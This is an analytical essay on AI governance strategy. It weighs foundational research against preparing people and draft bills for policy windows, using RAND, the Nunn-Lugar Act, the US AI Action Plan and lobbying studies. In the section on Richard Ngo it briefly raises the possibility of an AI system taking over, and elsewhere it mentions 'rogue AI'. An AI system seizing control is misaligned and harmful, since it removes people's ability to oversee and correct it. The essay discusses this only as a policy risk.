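RAND's ideas were used earlier, however, because RAND had a client. It began as a project for the US Army Air Forces, and the Air Force remained its main funder through the 1950s. Albert Wohlstetter's work on second strikes, a classic example of foundational research in strategy, was partly reactive because it grew out of a practical Air Force question about where to base bombers. The Air Force acted on some of his findings years before he published his well-known article on the subject in 1959.

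The client supplied money, classified information and officers who could use the results. Wallsten's institute would have no client, because he thinks that closeness to power distorts research and that dependence on federal money later weakened RAND. He also says that strategists needed only the broad facts about nuclear weapons, so his scholars would not need access to companies' models. But he wants the institute redesigned or abandoned if its research has not informed any decisions after five years, a test that would be harder to pass without a client. RAND's basing study would probably have passed it, but the treaty would have come too late to count.

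Wallsten acknowledges that RAND's analysts assumed people behave predictably and rationally, which contributed to disastrous misjudgements in Vietnam, and that they had great influence without democratic oversight. Improvised engineering and lessons from near misses did more than strategic theory to keep nuclear weapons safe in daily operations. RAND's concepts also suited two superpowers that could roughly observe each other's forces, whereas AI involves many states, thousands of companies and capabilities that outsiders struggle to see. Nobody can know whether the same ideas would have emerged without RAND.

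### What foundational research covers

The Institute for Law & AI's review of the field, *Advanced AI Governance*, divides research into three kinds. Problem-clarifying research is about understanding the challenge, as in Stuart Armstrong's 2016 model of an AI race in which competing teams trade safety for speed. Option-identifying research is about who could act and by what means. In 2025, for example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative catalogued ways to verify an international AI agreement, including inspection of computing facilities. Prescriptive research makes specific recommendations. In 2023, for example, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out computing power should check who their customers are, as banks do.

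The study in the opening example is option-identifying, and it would become prescriptive if the researchers drafted a rule. Any of the three kinds of research can be foundational. Prescriptive research can also be reactive, as when a committee asks for replacement wording.

The review found more organised work on the problem than on concrete proposals, which fits Green-Lowe's complaint about remote research. If Wallsten is right, plenty of work has already gone into clarifying the problem without giving policymakers shared concepts, and another paper of the same kind may not help much.

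### Rules that need tools nobody has built

A government can know what it wants to do and still lack the means to do it. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared rules and policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technology needed to implement them. The table lists four of the gaps they found.

| Aim | Source | What was missing in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce bias in training data | EU AI Act | An accepted definition of fairness and a method for applying it |
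| Make developers report very large training runs | EU AI Act, 2023 US executive order | A way to check whether someone is training a large model |
| Test powerful models for serious risks | EU AI Act, 2023 US executive order | Any test at all for many risks, and confidence in the tests that existed |
| Identify AI-generated content | 2023 US executive order | Reliable detection of content without a watermark |

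Progress since then has been uneven. Governments have become better at testing AI models. According to Wallsten's inventory of institutions, the British government's AI institute has tested more than 16 models before release and published its testing software. Researchers have also worked out how a regulator might detect large training runs from cloud providers' records, electricity use or the movement of chips, but in 2026 Wallsten still described these methods as proposals that nobody had validated as working systems.

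Governments adopted rules despite these gaps, as the EU did with its AI Act. A developer can report a training run even if officials cannot detect a hidden one. Missing tools cause trouble later, when a regulator has to catch a false report or decide whether a test result means anything. Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed requirements could burden research and favour large companies without making anyone safer.

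They want technical research aimed at the gaps and more technical experts inside government, so that the people writing a rule know what it requires. They do not conclude that governments should wait. Segerie's point that using imperfect tests shows where they fail applies here too. But somebody still has to fix the tests, and much of that work is engineering that six policy researchers cannot do. The researchers can do work like the study in the opening example, on checking developers' reports.

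### Locking in the wrong rule

Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation and the main staff writer of the US government's AI Action Plan, thinks acting too early can do lasting damage. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told Rob Wiblin in a December 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He doesn't know whether AI companies will come to resemble utilities or monopolies, or whether freely available models will spread power usefully or do harm. A law that assumes one answer could help bring about a world nobody wanted. In a summary of the interview, Wiblin says such a law might address rogue AI when the real issue was concentrated power.

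In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) uses compute thresholds as the main example of a tool that becomes outdated. Ball notes that developers learned to make much more capable "reasoning" models by adding large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, after the initial training. Many of legislators' earlier thresholds would have missed these models, which were plainly among the most advanced.

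Ball puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. If that means a fourfold gain, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later by using about 6 × 10^24, one-sixteenth as many. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover the newer model. Thresholds can also become too broad, because as computing gets cheaper, smaller firms cross a line that legislators drew for the largest ones. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models.

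Future models may pose a deeper problem for laws built around tests before release. Developers might enable a model to learn on the job by giving it a very long working record to consult, or by letting it continually change its own parameters. Ball thinks the first would need little new governance, whereas the second would bring different risks. A model that keeps changing is no longer quite the one an auditor tested, so such laws would suit the first design much better.

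Ball supports some early action. For example, he favours an early move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, because the threat is well defined. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but backed its narrower successor, SB 53, the next year. He changed his mind partly because o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI released about a month after the final amendments to SB 1047, convinced him that serious capabilities were close, and partly because he and the bill's supporters had come to understand each other better.

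This history makes it harder to use Ball's argument to defend foundational research. He became more willing to regulate after a company released a product and after he talked with opponents. Waiting gave him this information whether or not anyone was doing governance research. Lock-in is a reason to fund research only if the research can reduce the uncertainty that makes a rule risky, and some questions about future models can't be answered until developers build those models.

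Delay can also lock things in. Wallsten cites Steven Callander, who argues that while officials are still working out how to regulate a young industry, its companies are building up the political influence to get rules that suit them. The longer policymakers spend learning, the less they may be able to do with the knowledge. Wiblin pressed Ball on two related points, that legislators who pass a rule early have time to see how it works and correct it, and that the situation may never become clear.

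How hard a rule is to reverse depends partly on its form. Green-Lowe values legislation because Congress rarely repeals its own laws, but Ball sees this as a reason for caution. An executive order is easier to undo, as when the 2023 order was revoked. Legislators can also write a review date into a statute or let an agency adjust a threshold. These provisions address part of Ball's objection, but they do not help if the law regulates the wrong thing.

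In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity to regulate competently later. They accept that experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive and what form it will take, but warn that "delay carries its own risks". Legislators would still have to act in the short term, because a government has to decide to hire experts and pay for them.

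### Raising alarm before having a plan

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, worries about the harm campaigners can cause. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) argues that a founder who fails loses the company, whereas people who shape AI regulation can do as much harm as the good they hoped to do. His example is environmentalism, which he says obstructed nuclear power and clean energy, although he also credits it with directing money to solar power. He admitted that he was being provocative and invited listeners to discount his claims by about a fifth.

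He then lists ways the AI safety movement could make similar mistakes. Restrictions on openly available models might slow research into how models work internally. Central control over AI might make it easier for an AI system to take over, and badly written rules might stop companies from using new safety techniques. His warning is most serious for campaigners who raise alarm before they have a specific proposal, because other people will then decide how to act on that alarm.

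In an earlier essay, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Ngo argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to increase its power, for example by raising money and gaining influence in government, whatever its members' motives. Outsiders cannot easily check those motives, so they resist. Ngo's examples of this resistance include hostile journalism, criticism of billionaire donors and the growth of a movement for faster, open AI development. He recommends informing the public and helping competent people into positions of responsibility, since he expects many of them to become worried about AI as it improves. Segerie, by contrast, wants advocates to win over the most influential officials now.

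Ngo's cases show that backlash happened, but not how much of it a different strategy would have avoided. A later reviewer of the essay thought AI safety would probably become polarised in American politics once it was prominent, however carefully its supporters behaved. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated, and suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition. If so, the community needed more political organising earlier, which is closer to Green-Lowe's remedy than to a research programme.

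Advocates can also offer legislators specific proposals, not just warnings. CAIP published a model bill, and even Wallsten says there is "no shortage of policy proposals". Ball, a sceptic about regulation, has a detailed plan for private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, to certify AI developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Campaigning for any of these proposals gives legislators something definite to accept, amend or reject. Nobody has shown that the proposals would work, so Wallsten's complaint about missing evidence still applies.

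Researchers can do harm too. In a later post, *What just happened?*, Ngo wrote that alignment research is not currently "robustly good for the world" under any widespread definition. He was writing about technical work on AI systems, but a governance study can also mislead the officials who rely on it, so the ten-person organisation cannot assume that slower research is harmless.

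## The case for preparing people and drafts before a window opens

Green-Lowe and Wallsten disagree about what an organisation should do this year. Other writers treat the choice as a question of order. They think an organisation should prepare people and drafts while nobody in government is asking for help, then use them when a policy window opens. On this view, the ten-person organisation in the opening example would judge its study partly by whether the work so far lets it send the committee a good answer in June.

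People who hold this view disagree about what to prepare. Some would keep written proposals, such as model bills and draft rules. These cost little to keep and anybody can use them, but they go out of date. Others would invest in people who know the subject and whom officials trust. Such people can adapt to circumstances that no draft covered, but they need salaries and can leave.

### Ideas lying around

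The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for keeping policy proposals ready. In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around" (quoted in Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises*, 2023). He thought his side's basic job was to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them "alive and available" until they became politically possible.

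Friedman wanted freer markets and smaller government, but his opponents also use his advice. Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023) calls him a monster but agrees with the advice. It dates the remark ten years too early.

Friedman's claim is stronger than Kingdon's, because Kingdon also describes scheduled windows, which open without a crisis. Friedman's phrase "lying around" also makes keeping drafts ready sound easier than it is. CAIP rewrote its model bill after a year, and a bill with a fixed compute threshold would need regular revision for the reasons Ball gives. A small organisation can probably keep only a few drafts usable.

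### Dafoe's model of research

In *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2020), a political scientist who then led the research group GovAI, argued for investing in people. He started from uncertainty about what advanced AI will be like. It might be a single agent far more capable than any human, or a large population of systems, some more like services or companies than agents. It might also be a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes wages, surveillance and military power without taking control.

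If the first picture is right, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build such an agent. In the other two, the danger is spread over many scenarios, and often no one is clearly to blame. Dafoe compares it to the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change. He takes all three pictures seriously, so he wants a broad portfolio of work with close links to computer science, social science and government.

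He then sets out what he calls an asset-decision model of how research has an effect. Research produces assets that later help somebody make an important decision well. That person could be a company head, a general, a diplomat or an activist. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared view of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and contacts that get those advisers a hearing.

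Many people value research only for its written answers, a view Dafoe calls the product model. This model suits a well-defined problem such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from its other effects. Research draws in experts from other fields, makes researchers more competent, gives standing to people with thoughtful views, and trains and places junior staff. He thinks written answers make up a larger share of the value in technical AI safety, but still less than half.

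Dafoe doesn't explain how he arrived at 80%, and he was running an organisation that trained researchers. But if he is roughly right, most of the value of the year-long study in the opening example would lie in what the three researchers learn and whom they meet. Pausing for two weeks to answer the committee would delay the report, which is the smaller part of the value, and a good answer might add to what they learn and whom they meet. The organisation would lose far more if the researchers finished the report and then left the field than it would from the delay.

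He still advises researchers to aim for good written work, because they gain skill and reputation by doing serious research. He also says the product model fits better as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent, and gives the example of drafting the constitution of an important new institution.

Dafoe is most sceptical about detailed plans. He predicts that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", because too much depends on which governments are involved, what the danger is and how people see it. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, and quotes Eisenhower: "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". His years of work on the problem taught him lessons that he finds hard to write down but believes he could apply when needed.

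### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

Dafoe's main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need to control them. But the outcome in 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells could not have foreseen, including Soviet espionage, the bargaining over Eastern Europe, the rules of the new United Nations and the personalities of Truman and Stalin.

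The most serious proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants who wrote it. The report proposed that an international authority run the dangerous stages of atomic energy production, starting with uranium mines, so that peace would not depend on inspectors catching cheats in national plants. Dafoe says the report would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, almost stopped it. In Dafoe's view, Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, then distorted it and argued for it badly. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

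Dafoe concludes that the world needs experts on many subjects who can adapt what they know to the problem that arises, and who have trusted access to the people with power. The episode supports preparing people before preparing drafts, since the consultants wrote their report in about two months without a blueprint. But they had learned about atomic weapons largely through the government's secret project, and an outside research group could not have trained them.

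The plan also failed. The experts had access while drafting it but lost control once Baruch took over. Groves's advantage was his control of information about nuclear weapons and uranium supplies, which Dafoe says he used to persuade American officials, wrongly, that their monopoly would last a long time. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted the original version. At the least, a field that wants to repeat the attempt needs prepared people among the negotiators as well as the drafters.

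### The Harvard study and the Nunn-Lugar Act

In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. A Harvard team led by Ashton Carter studied how the Soviet government might lose control of the weapons. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991) recommended that the United States pay to help secure them. Within weeks Congress had passed a law to do so, known as the Nunn-Lugar Act after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican.

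| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | A coup against Mikhail Gorbachev fails. Nunn visits Moscow and returns convinced that America must help secure the weapons |
| Late October to mid-November | Four Soviet visitors, including a deputy minister of atomic energy, ask Washington for help |
| 13 November | Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdraw a broader aid proposal after strong opposition |
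| 19 November | Carter briefs Nunn and Lugar, then stays behind to draft a bill with three of their aides |
| 21 November | Carter repeats the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast |
| 25 November | The Senate votes 86 to 8 to provide $500 million |
| 12 December | President Bush signs the law |

Bernstein and Wood (2010), in *The Origins of Nunn-Lugar and Cooperative Threat Reduction*, date the vote to 25 November. Carter and his colleague William Perry dated it to 28 November, but that was Thanksgiving.

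In *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), the historian Benjamin Soskis reviews the evidence on what the study and the foundations behind it contributed. He notes that some accounts treat the failed proposal as a scientific control, since a similar bill passed a few weeks later, after senators had heard Carter. It is a poor control because Lugar's support had also made the bill bipartisan, the sponsors had narrowed it to nuclear security, and Soviet officials had asked for help in person.

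The senators did not get the idea from Harvard either. Nunn had been working on it since August, and his staff and Lugar's were already planning something similar when Carter arrived. Lugar told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that his interest went back to arms talks in Geneva in 1986. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a comparable law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union ceased to exist two weeks after Bush signed the law.

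The written work in this episode was new, although the episode looks like a case of an idea already lying around. Harvard dates the study to November 1991. A former member of Harvard's staff recalled that Nunn's interest had sped up the work and sharpened its focus, and that Carter did not go to the meeting to promote a particular programme. Carter and the aides wrote the bill only after the meeting.

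The people had been ready for much longer. The Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, had funded work on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, and in 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution $5 million over five years. Carter and Perry had often met Nunn and Lugar at events that Carnegie paid for, and Carnegie's president arranged the briefing on 19 November. Both experts later joined the Clinton administration, where Perry became secretary of defense and Carter ran the programme. The case therefore supports Dafoe more than Friedman. However, Soskis found that his sources covered the decade of grants least, and that decade matters most for the argument about preparation. The funding was also very large, and a small organisation could have been only one of many recipients.

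The programme achieved a great deal. Soskis cites a count of 7,514 warheads dismantled or eliminated by 2009. In *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?*, Allison (2012) records that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had returned all their strategic warheads to Russia by the end of 1996, and gives much of the credit to American diplomacy and the Russian military.

### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

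Dean Ball, who worked in the White House, is a more recent example of a prepared person. Ball worked mainly in management before writing about AI, and presented a first AI essay in September 2023. In *Take Off*, an April 2025 post on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball counted 75 essays in 16 months and more than 7,500 readers.

On 23 January 2025 President Trump gave officials 180 days to write a national plan for AI. In Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself*, Dean Ball recalls that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked him to join the office and lead the drafting. He arrived in mid-April, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*, with about half of the 180 days gone. Ball wrote a first draft in roughly two weeks. He told Statecraft in *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that by late April the text was about 75% similar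 to the version the White House published on 23 July.

Getting agencies to agree took most of the remaining time. Ball sent each agency only the sections that concerned it, so he ran 20 to 40 small negotiations instead of one large one. He also used AI to simulate objections agencies might raise.

Ball says he did most of the research before he took the job, and that anyone entering the White House has to arrive "with ideas fully baked". In a later Hyperdimensional essay, he explains that a new adviser might have 20 or 30 minutes to think about a request on the first day, but five at most by the end of the first month. Ball wanted the plan he was drafting to have a section on agriculture, but it was published without one because he did not have enough proposals he was confident in. That omission is good evidence that preparation affects what gets into a plan.

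Ball's influence on the plan is harder to judge. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* lists the plan's authors as Kratsios, David Sacks (the president's AI adviser) and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and Ball says he was far from the sole author. The president had already ordered a plan and set its aim of American dominance, so someone would have written one without Ball. The plan recommends actions to agencies but cannot compel agencies to take them.

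Ball's most developed proposal was a paper on private certification of AI developers, which he completed the weekend before he announced the job. It was of little direct use because the legal protection it offered developers would require legislation, and the plan covered only what agencies could do under existing law. As Dafoe would expect, Ball's general knowledge was more useful. He had gained some of it by arguing about bills then under debate, such as SB 1047, so he had been preparing and reacting at the same time.

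The White House also received more than 10,000 public comments, and Ball found a small share of them extremely useful, including specific proposals on power for data centres. An organisation with a good draft ready could have influenced the plan by responding to the consultation, even if it had nobody inside government.

People also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Ball left the government for a think tank on 11 August 2025, and Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* reported in June 2026 that he would join OpenAI that July to lead a policy team.

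### Placing people in government

Fellowships try to make such moves routine. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026). According to a Horizon job advert, reposted by Misujob as *Senior Program Associate*, the programme has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and is adding 35 in 2026, and a large majority of fellows stay in policy or public service.

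Congress is short of such people. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants it to rebuild the technical advice service it lost in 1995. In *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, Irwin (2026) found that apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Green-Lowe estimates that each staffer spends at most half an hour a year on AI. At that rate, one fellow working on AI for 1,800 hours a year would spend at least as much time on it as 3,600 staffers.

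Critics object to letting outside donors pay for government staff. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes one critic who called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows might help write AI laws. Horizon replied that it does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. This split makes a partisan scheme less likely, but it does not resolve the objection to outside funding.

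Horizon's reply also limits what it can count as success. If the programme has no policy goals, a law that a fellow worked on is not evidence for or against it, and the number of placements is evidence only that offices wanted the help. A small organisation whose researcher becomes a fellow should not expect an ally on the committee, because the fellow works for the office. The organisation in the opening example would have lost a third of its study team, though the field might gain. Researchers who moved into government also contributed to the chip export controls, and RAND staff helped with the 2023 executive order.

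### Quiet work inside institutions

Organisations can also build trust with officials without joining the government. Graham Allison, a Harvard professor, was in Moscow during the August 1991 coup. On the flight home he wrote a private memo warning that the Soviet Union might lose control of nuclear weapons. He could send it straight to Colin Powell, the most senior officer in the US military, because they had worked together under President Reagan.

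Charbel-Raphaël Segerie describes similar work in a companion to his essay on political will. About 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible to outsiders and consists of private memos and letters, each written for one policymaker. He used to arrive at meetings with prepared warnings and insist on giving them, a style he calls the bazooka. This can work in a parliament with hundreds of members, but in an executive branch where perhaps three or four people matter, and all know one another, one bad meeting can end the relationship. CeSIA now tries first to be useful on whatever the official is working on that month. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to CeSIA's main concern.

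Segerie points to some results outsiders can check. While working on the questionnaire that AI companies answer under the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme, CeSIA made sure it included questions about whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which risks become unacceptable. He admits that he does not know who was responsible for many larger decisions.

A commenter who works in the same French circles doubted that CeSIA had caused some of the successes Segerie partly credits to it. The commenter was more troubled that nobody reviews a private memo to correct its mistakes, so bad advice does not damage the adviser's reputation, though it may make it harder for other groups to get access. Trusted advisers are also tempted to avoid subjects that might annoy the official. Segerie acknowledges that an adviser risks becoming a sycophant, and says they must at some point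 state the risks plainly. He also concedes that access to ministers' offices may end on election day.

### Preparation as an excuse

An organisation that builds capacity can always say that its moment has not come. Dafoe gives no date or event at which preparation should stop, and nobody can show that a group chose badly if it never publishes a firm proposal. His remark about urgent problems offers a partial answer. Once legislators are writing bills on a subject, they need text, so the organisation should start using what it has prepared. Segerie says more bluntly that organisations should produce enough prestigious work to earn some standing and then stop overproducing it.

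Measurement is more difficult. Counts of fellows, readers and memos have the same weakness as CAIP's count of meetings. Short deadlines for results might also end useful preparation. Carnegie had funded its nuclear programme for eight years when the Nunn-Lugar Act passed. A reviewer who asked in 1988 which laws the programme had changed might have closed it.

Readiness is easier to observe than influence. Carter helped to draft a bill on the day of his first briefing, and Ball needed two weeks for a national plan. An organisation could test its staff by giving them a live bill without warning, allowing two weeks to work on it, and asking a former legislative lawyer whether the result is usable. It could also record when it last revised each draft and which officials have asked for its help unprompted. Good results would not prove that the organisation will change a decision, but repeated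 failure would be a good reason to stop counting the work as preparation.

The ten-person organisation faces this test in practice when it receives the committee's letter. The three researchers have done half of their interviews and have no findings to publish, but they should already be able to tell the committee which of the bill's reporting duties a regulator could check.

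## How often policy changes, and whether the moment can be foreseen

Green-Lowe, Wallsten and Dafoe make different assumptions about timing. Green-Lowe expects openings to come often enough to make repeated attempts worthwhile. Wallsten expects that policymakers will still need better concepts in ten years, and Dafoe doubts that anyone can predict far in advance what an opening will look like. The best evidence on these assumptions comes from American lobbying around 2000.

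For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 randomly chosen issues. This let them include the many proposals that made no progress, which most accounts of lobbying miss because they start from well-known cases.

### How the researchers chose and followed the issues

Nobody keeps a list of everything lobbyists work on, so the team started from the reports that lobbying organisations must file with Congress. In the 1996 reports, 5,907 organisations mentioned 49,518 issues. The team selected organisations with probability proportional to the number of issues each had mentioned, then asked a lobbyist there which issue they had worked on most recently. An organisation with 100 issues was 100 times as likely to be selected as an organisation with one, but each of those 100 issues had only a one-in-100 chance of being named. The two steps balance each other,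 so the sample represents what lobbyists were doing on an ordinary day.

The team approached 173 lobbyists, of whom 98 agreed to take part. It interviewed 315 people in all between 1999 and 2002, the last two years of the Clinton administration and the first two of George W. Bush's. The issues ranged from trade relations with China to the sale of bear organs. For each issue, the researchers grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", whether or not they worked together. They found 214 sides and 2,221 leading participants, about 40% of whom were government officials.

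The team recorded each issue's outcome by the end of the two-year Congress in which they first heard about it, and again by the end of the next one. They called a change significant if it was likely to have a large effect on the people it covered, and noted that its supporters usually got most or all of what they wanted. Modest changes were smaller and usually gave supporters only part of what they wanted. This coding mixes the size of a change with how much its supporters got, so it may exaggerate how often policy moves in large steps.

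### What happened to the 98 issues

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 (69%) | 58 (59%) |
| Modest change | 13 (13%) | 13 (13%) |
| Significant change | 17 (17%) | 27 (28%) |

After four years, significant change was more than twice as common as modest change. Policy first changed in the second period on ten issues, and in all ten cases the change was significant.

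Lobbyists seldom gave up on an issue. They were active on 62 of the 98 issues before the first two-year period and still active after it, which means at least six years of work. Campaigners for newborn hearing tests made the same basic argument in Congress for a decade before they won 22 grants to states in 1999, worth about $150,000 each. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that Washington rewards patience. They cite earlier research by Jeffrey Berry, one of the team, which found that citizen groups gained influence by keeping experts on the same subject for years, so that officials knew whom to call.

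However, the figures are not evidence that an issue's prospects improve with waiting. Policy changed on 30 of the 98 issues (31%) in the first two years, but on 10 of the remaining 68 (15%) in the next two. Lobbyists probably prefer to work on issues close to a decision, and policy on those would have changed first. The team also did not compare groups that persisted with similar groups that stopped.

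Most proposals failed without much opposition. In 1997 a congressional staff member copied an old list of professions into a budget law, and the list left out clinical social workers. As a result, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, did not pay them separately for treating patients in nursing homes, although it paid doctors that way. The social workers' lobbyists asked Congress to correct the mistake. Hardly anyone opposed them, but the correction was tedious, cost money and would not win anyone an election, and Congress did nothing. A typical two-year Congress receives almost 8,000 bills and passes about 400.

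New arguments rarely changed the terms of a debate. The researchers compared their first interviews with follow-up interviews and press coverage in the next Congress, and found a new framing on only four issues. On three of them, the new argument joined the old ones. Only the debate over a tax on telephone bills was completely reframed, when a weaker economy made the government's need for revenue the main consideration. The researchers studied reframing only on issues that people were already debating, so the result provides little evidence about how a new subject such as AI is first framed.

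### Why budgets have fat tails

Punctuated equilibrium predicts this preference for all or nothing, and a much larger set of figures on government spending shows it more clearly. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner collected 2,416 annual changes in about 60 categories of US federal spending between 1948 and 2000. If many small, independent influences pushed each budget up or down, the changes should roughly follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, with most values near the middle and almost none at the extremes. The actual distribution has a much taller peak and "fat tails", meaning far more extreme changes.

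A rough calculation shows that a normal curve fits poorly. Baumgartner and colleagues report more than 80 changes at each point between a 3% cut and an 8% increase. If each point on their chart covers one percentage point, that makes at least 960 changes in this central band. They also report 74 increases of more than 130% in a single year. The table compares these numbers with two normal curves centred on 2.5%. The narrow curve, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 11.5 percentage points, fits the central band, while the wide one, with a standard deviation of 68 points, fits the large increases.

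| Annual change in spending | Actual number | Narrow curve | Wide curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −3% and +8% | At least 960 | 960 | 170 |
| A cut of 13% | 20 | 34 | 14 |
| An increase above 130% | 74 | 0 | 74 |

No single normal curve can produce both the peak and the tail. The narrow curve also predicts too many moderate cuts, a small example of what *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public* calls the distribution's "weak shoulders". Percentages make some of the extreme changes look more dramatic than they were, since tripling a tiny programme costs little.

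*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found that the distribution of budget changes had the same general shape in many Western democracies, and that differences between countries matched differences in their institutions. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that friction increased at later stages of policymaking in all three. This would help explain why AI can be the subject of many hearings and few laws.

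The budget data avoid the coding problem in the lobbying study, because nobody had to judge whether a change was significant. But they are less useful for planning. The chart pools many programmes and years, so it shows how common large changes are but not when the next one will come. Legislators also have to pass a budget every year, but they don't have to pass an AI bill.

### Attention, money and allies

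An organisation could cope with rare change if it had good warning signs. Public attention, the most obvious sign, was only weakly related to policy change. Baumgartner and colleagues measured attention by combining press coverage with congressional activity such as bills and hearings. This measure's correlation with policy change was .04 after two years and .11 after four, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

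The researchers' detailed figures make it slightly more plausible that attention matters. After four years, policy had changed on 19 of the 34 issues with high or very high attention (56%) and on 21 of the other 64 (33%). Their test across all four levels of attention could not rule out chance. Even if the difference is real, journalists and politicians may pay more attention to issues on which policy already looks likely to change.

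Money was also a poor predictor of which side would win. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the issues where the team could make the comparison, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. One reason is that rich and poor groups often worked together. For example, when telephone companies campaigned against the tax on phone bills, they paid for the campaign and recruited consumer groups to make it more sympathetic. Another reason is that well-funded campaigns tend to attract well-funded opponents.

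Money seems to have been more useful for blocking change than for causing it. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 issues. The richer side wanted change on 12 of these, and policy changed on five, about the same rate as in the whole sample. On the other seven, the richer side wanted to keep the existing policy and succeeded on six.

The position of the president's administration mattered much more. The administration actively pushed for change on 12 issues, and significant change followed on seven of them within two years. It defended the existing policy on 18, and only one of those changed significantly in the same period. Part of this relationship probably arises because presidents choose proposals that they expect to work.

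The evidence that less senior allies help is mixed. Sides with more support from committee leaders and senior agency officials won somewhat more often. But for sides that wanted change, these allies made almost no difference after controlling for the administration's position and each side's relative resources. The claim that government allies matter more than money is therefore strongest for the White House, where small organisations are least likely to have allies. On average, citizen groups had less than half as many allies as corporations among party leaders and White House officials, but more among ordinary members of Congress and agency officials.

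### Whether anyone can see the moment coming

Baumgartner and colleagues built statistical models to predict policy outcomes from resources, allies, opposition and other obstacles. The models fitted better for sides defending the existing policy than for sides seeking change. On a scale where a higher number means a better fit, the model for defenders scored .29 after two years and .16 after four, while the model for sides seeking change scored .11 and .04.

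The researchers think prediction is difficult because people in Washington watch one another. A legislator may back a bill because others seem about to back it, and opponents may stop resisting once they expect to lose. Small early signs can then produce either a rush of support or nothing. The researchers could predict that such a system would produce many failures and some large changes, but not which proposal would succeed. A commentary on the book by the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a Washington think tank, says that even the cleverest lobbyists do not know which issues will open up to change or when.

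Some windows open on known dates. In this sample they included a farm bill, an aviation fund due for renewal, and American membership of the World Trade Organization, which Congress could reconsider every five years. Kingdon considered renewals a significant part of the legislative agenda, but Baumgartner and colleagues found that they made up a relatively small share of lobbyists' work. Lobbyists may put these issues aside between renewals, so a sample of current work could undercount them. Even so, an organisation that prepared only for scheduled decisions would miss most of what lobbyists were trying to change.

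Green-Lowe can use these results to defend the Center for AI Policy. Two years without a law was the normal outcome, even for organisations with far more money. But most of the campaigns in the sample lasted at least three times as long as CAIP did, so its plan needed funding that would last through several unsuccessful years. The results are also a reason not to treat every committee request as a rare chance. If the ten-person organisation in the opening example declines to comment on the bill in June, the issue will quite probably still be there when its study is finished.

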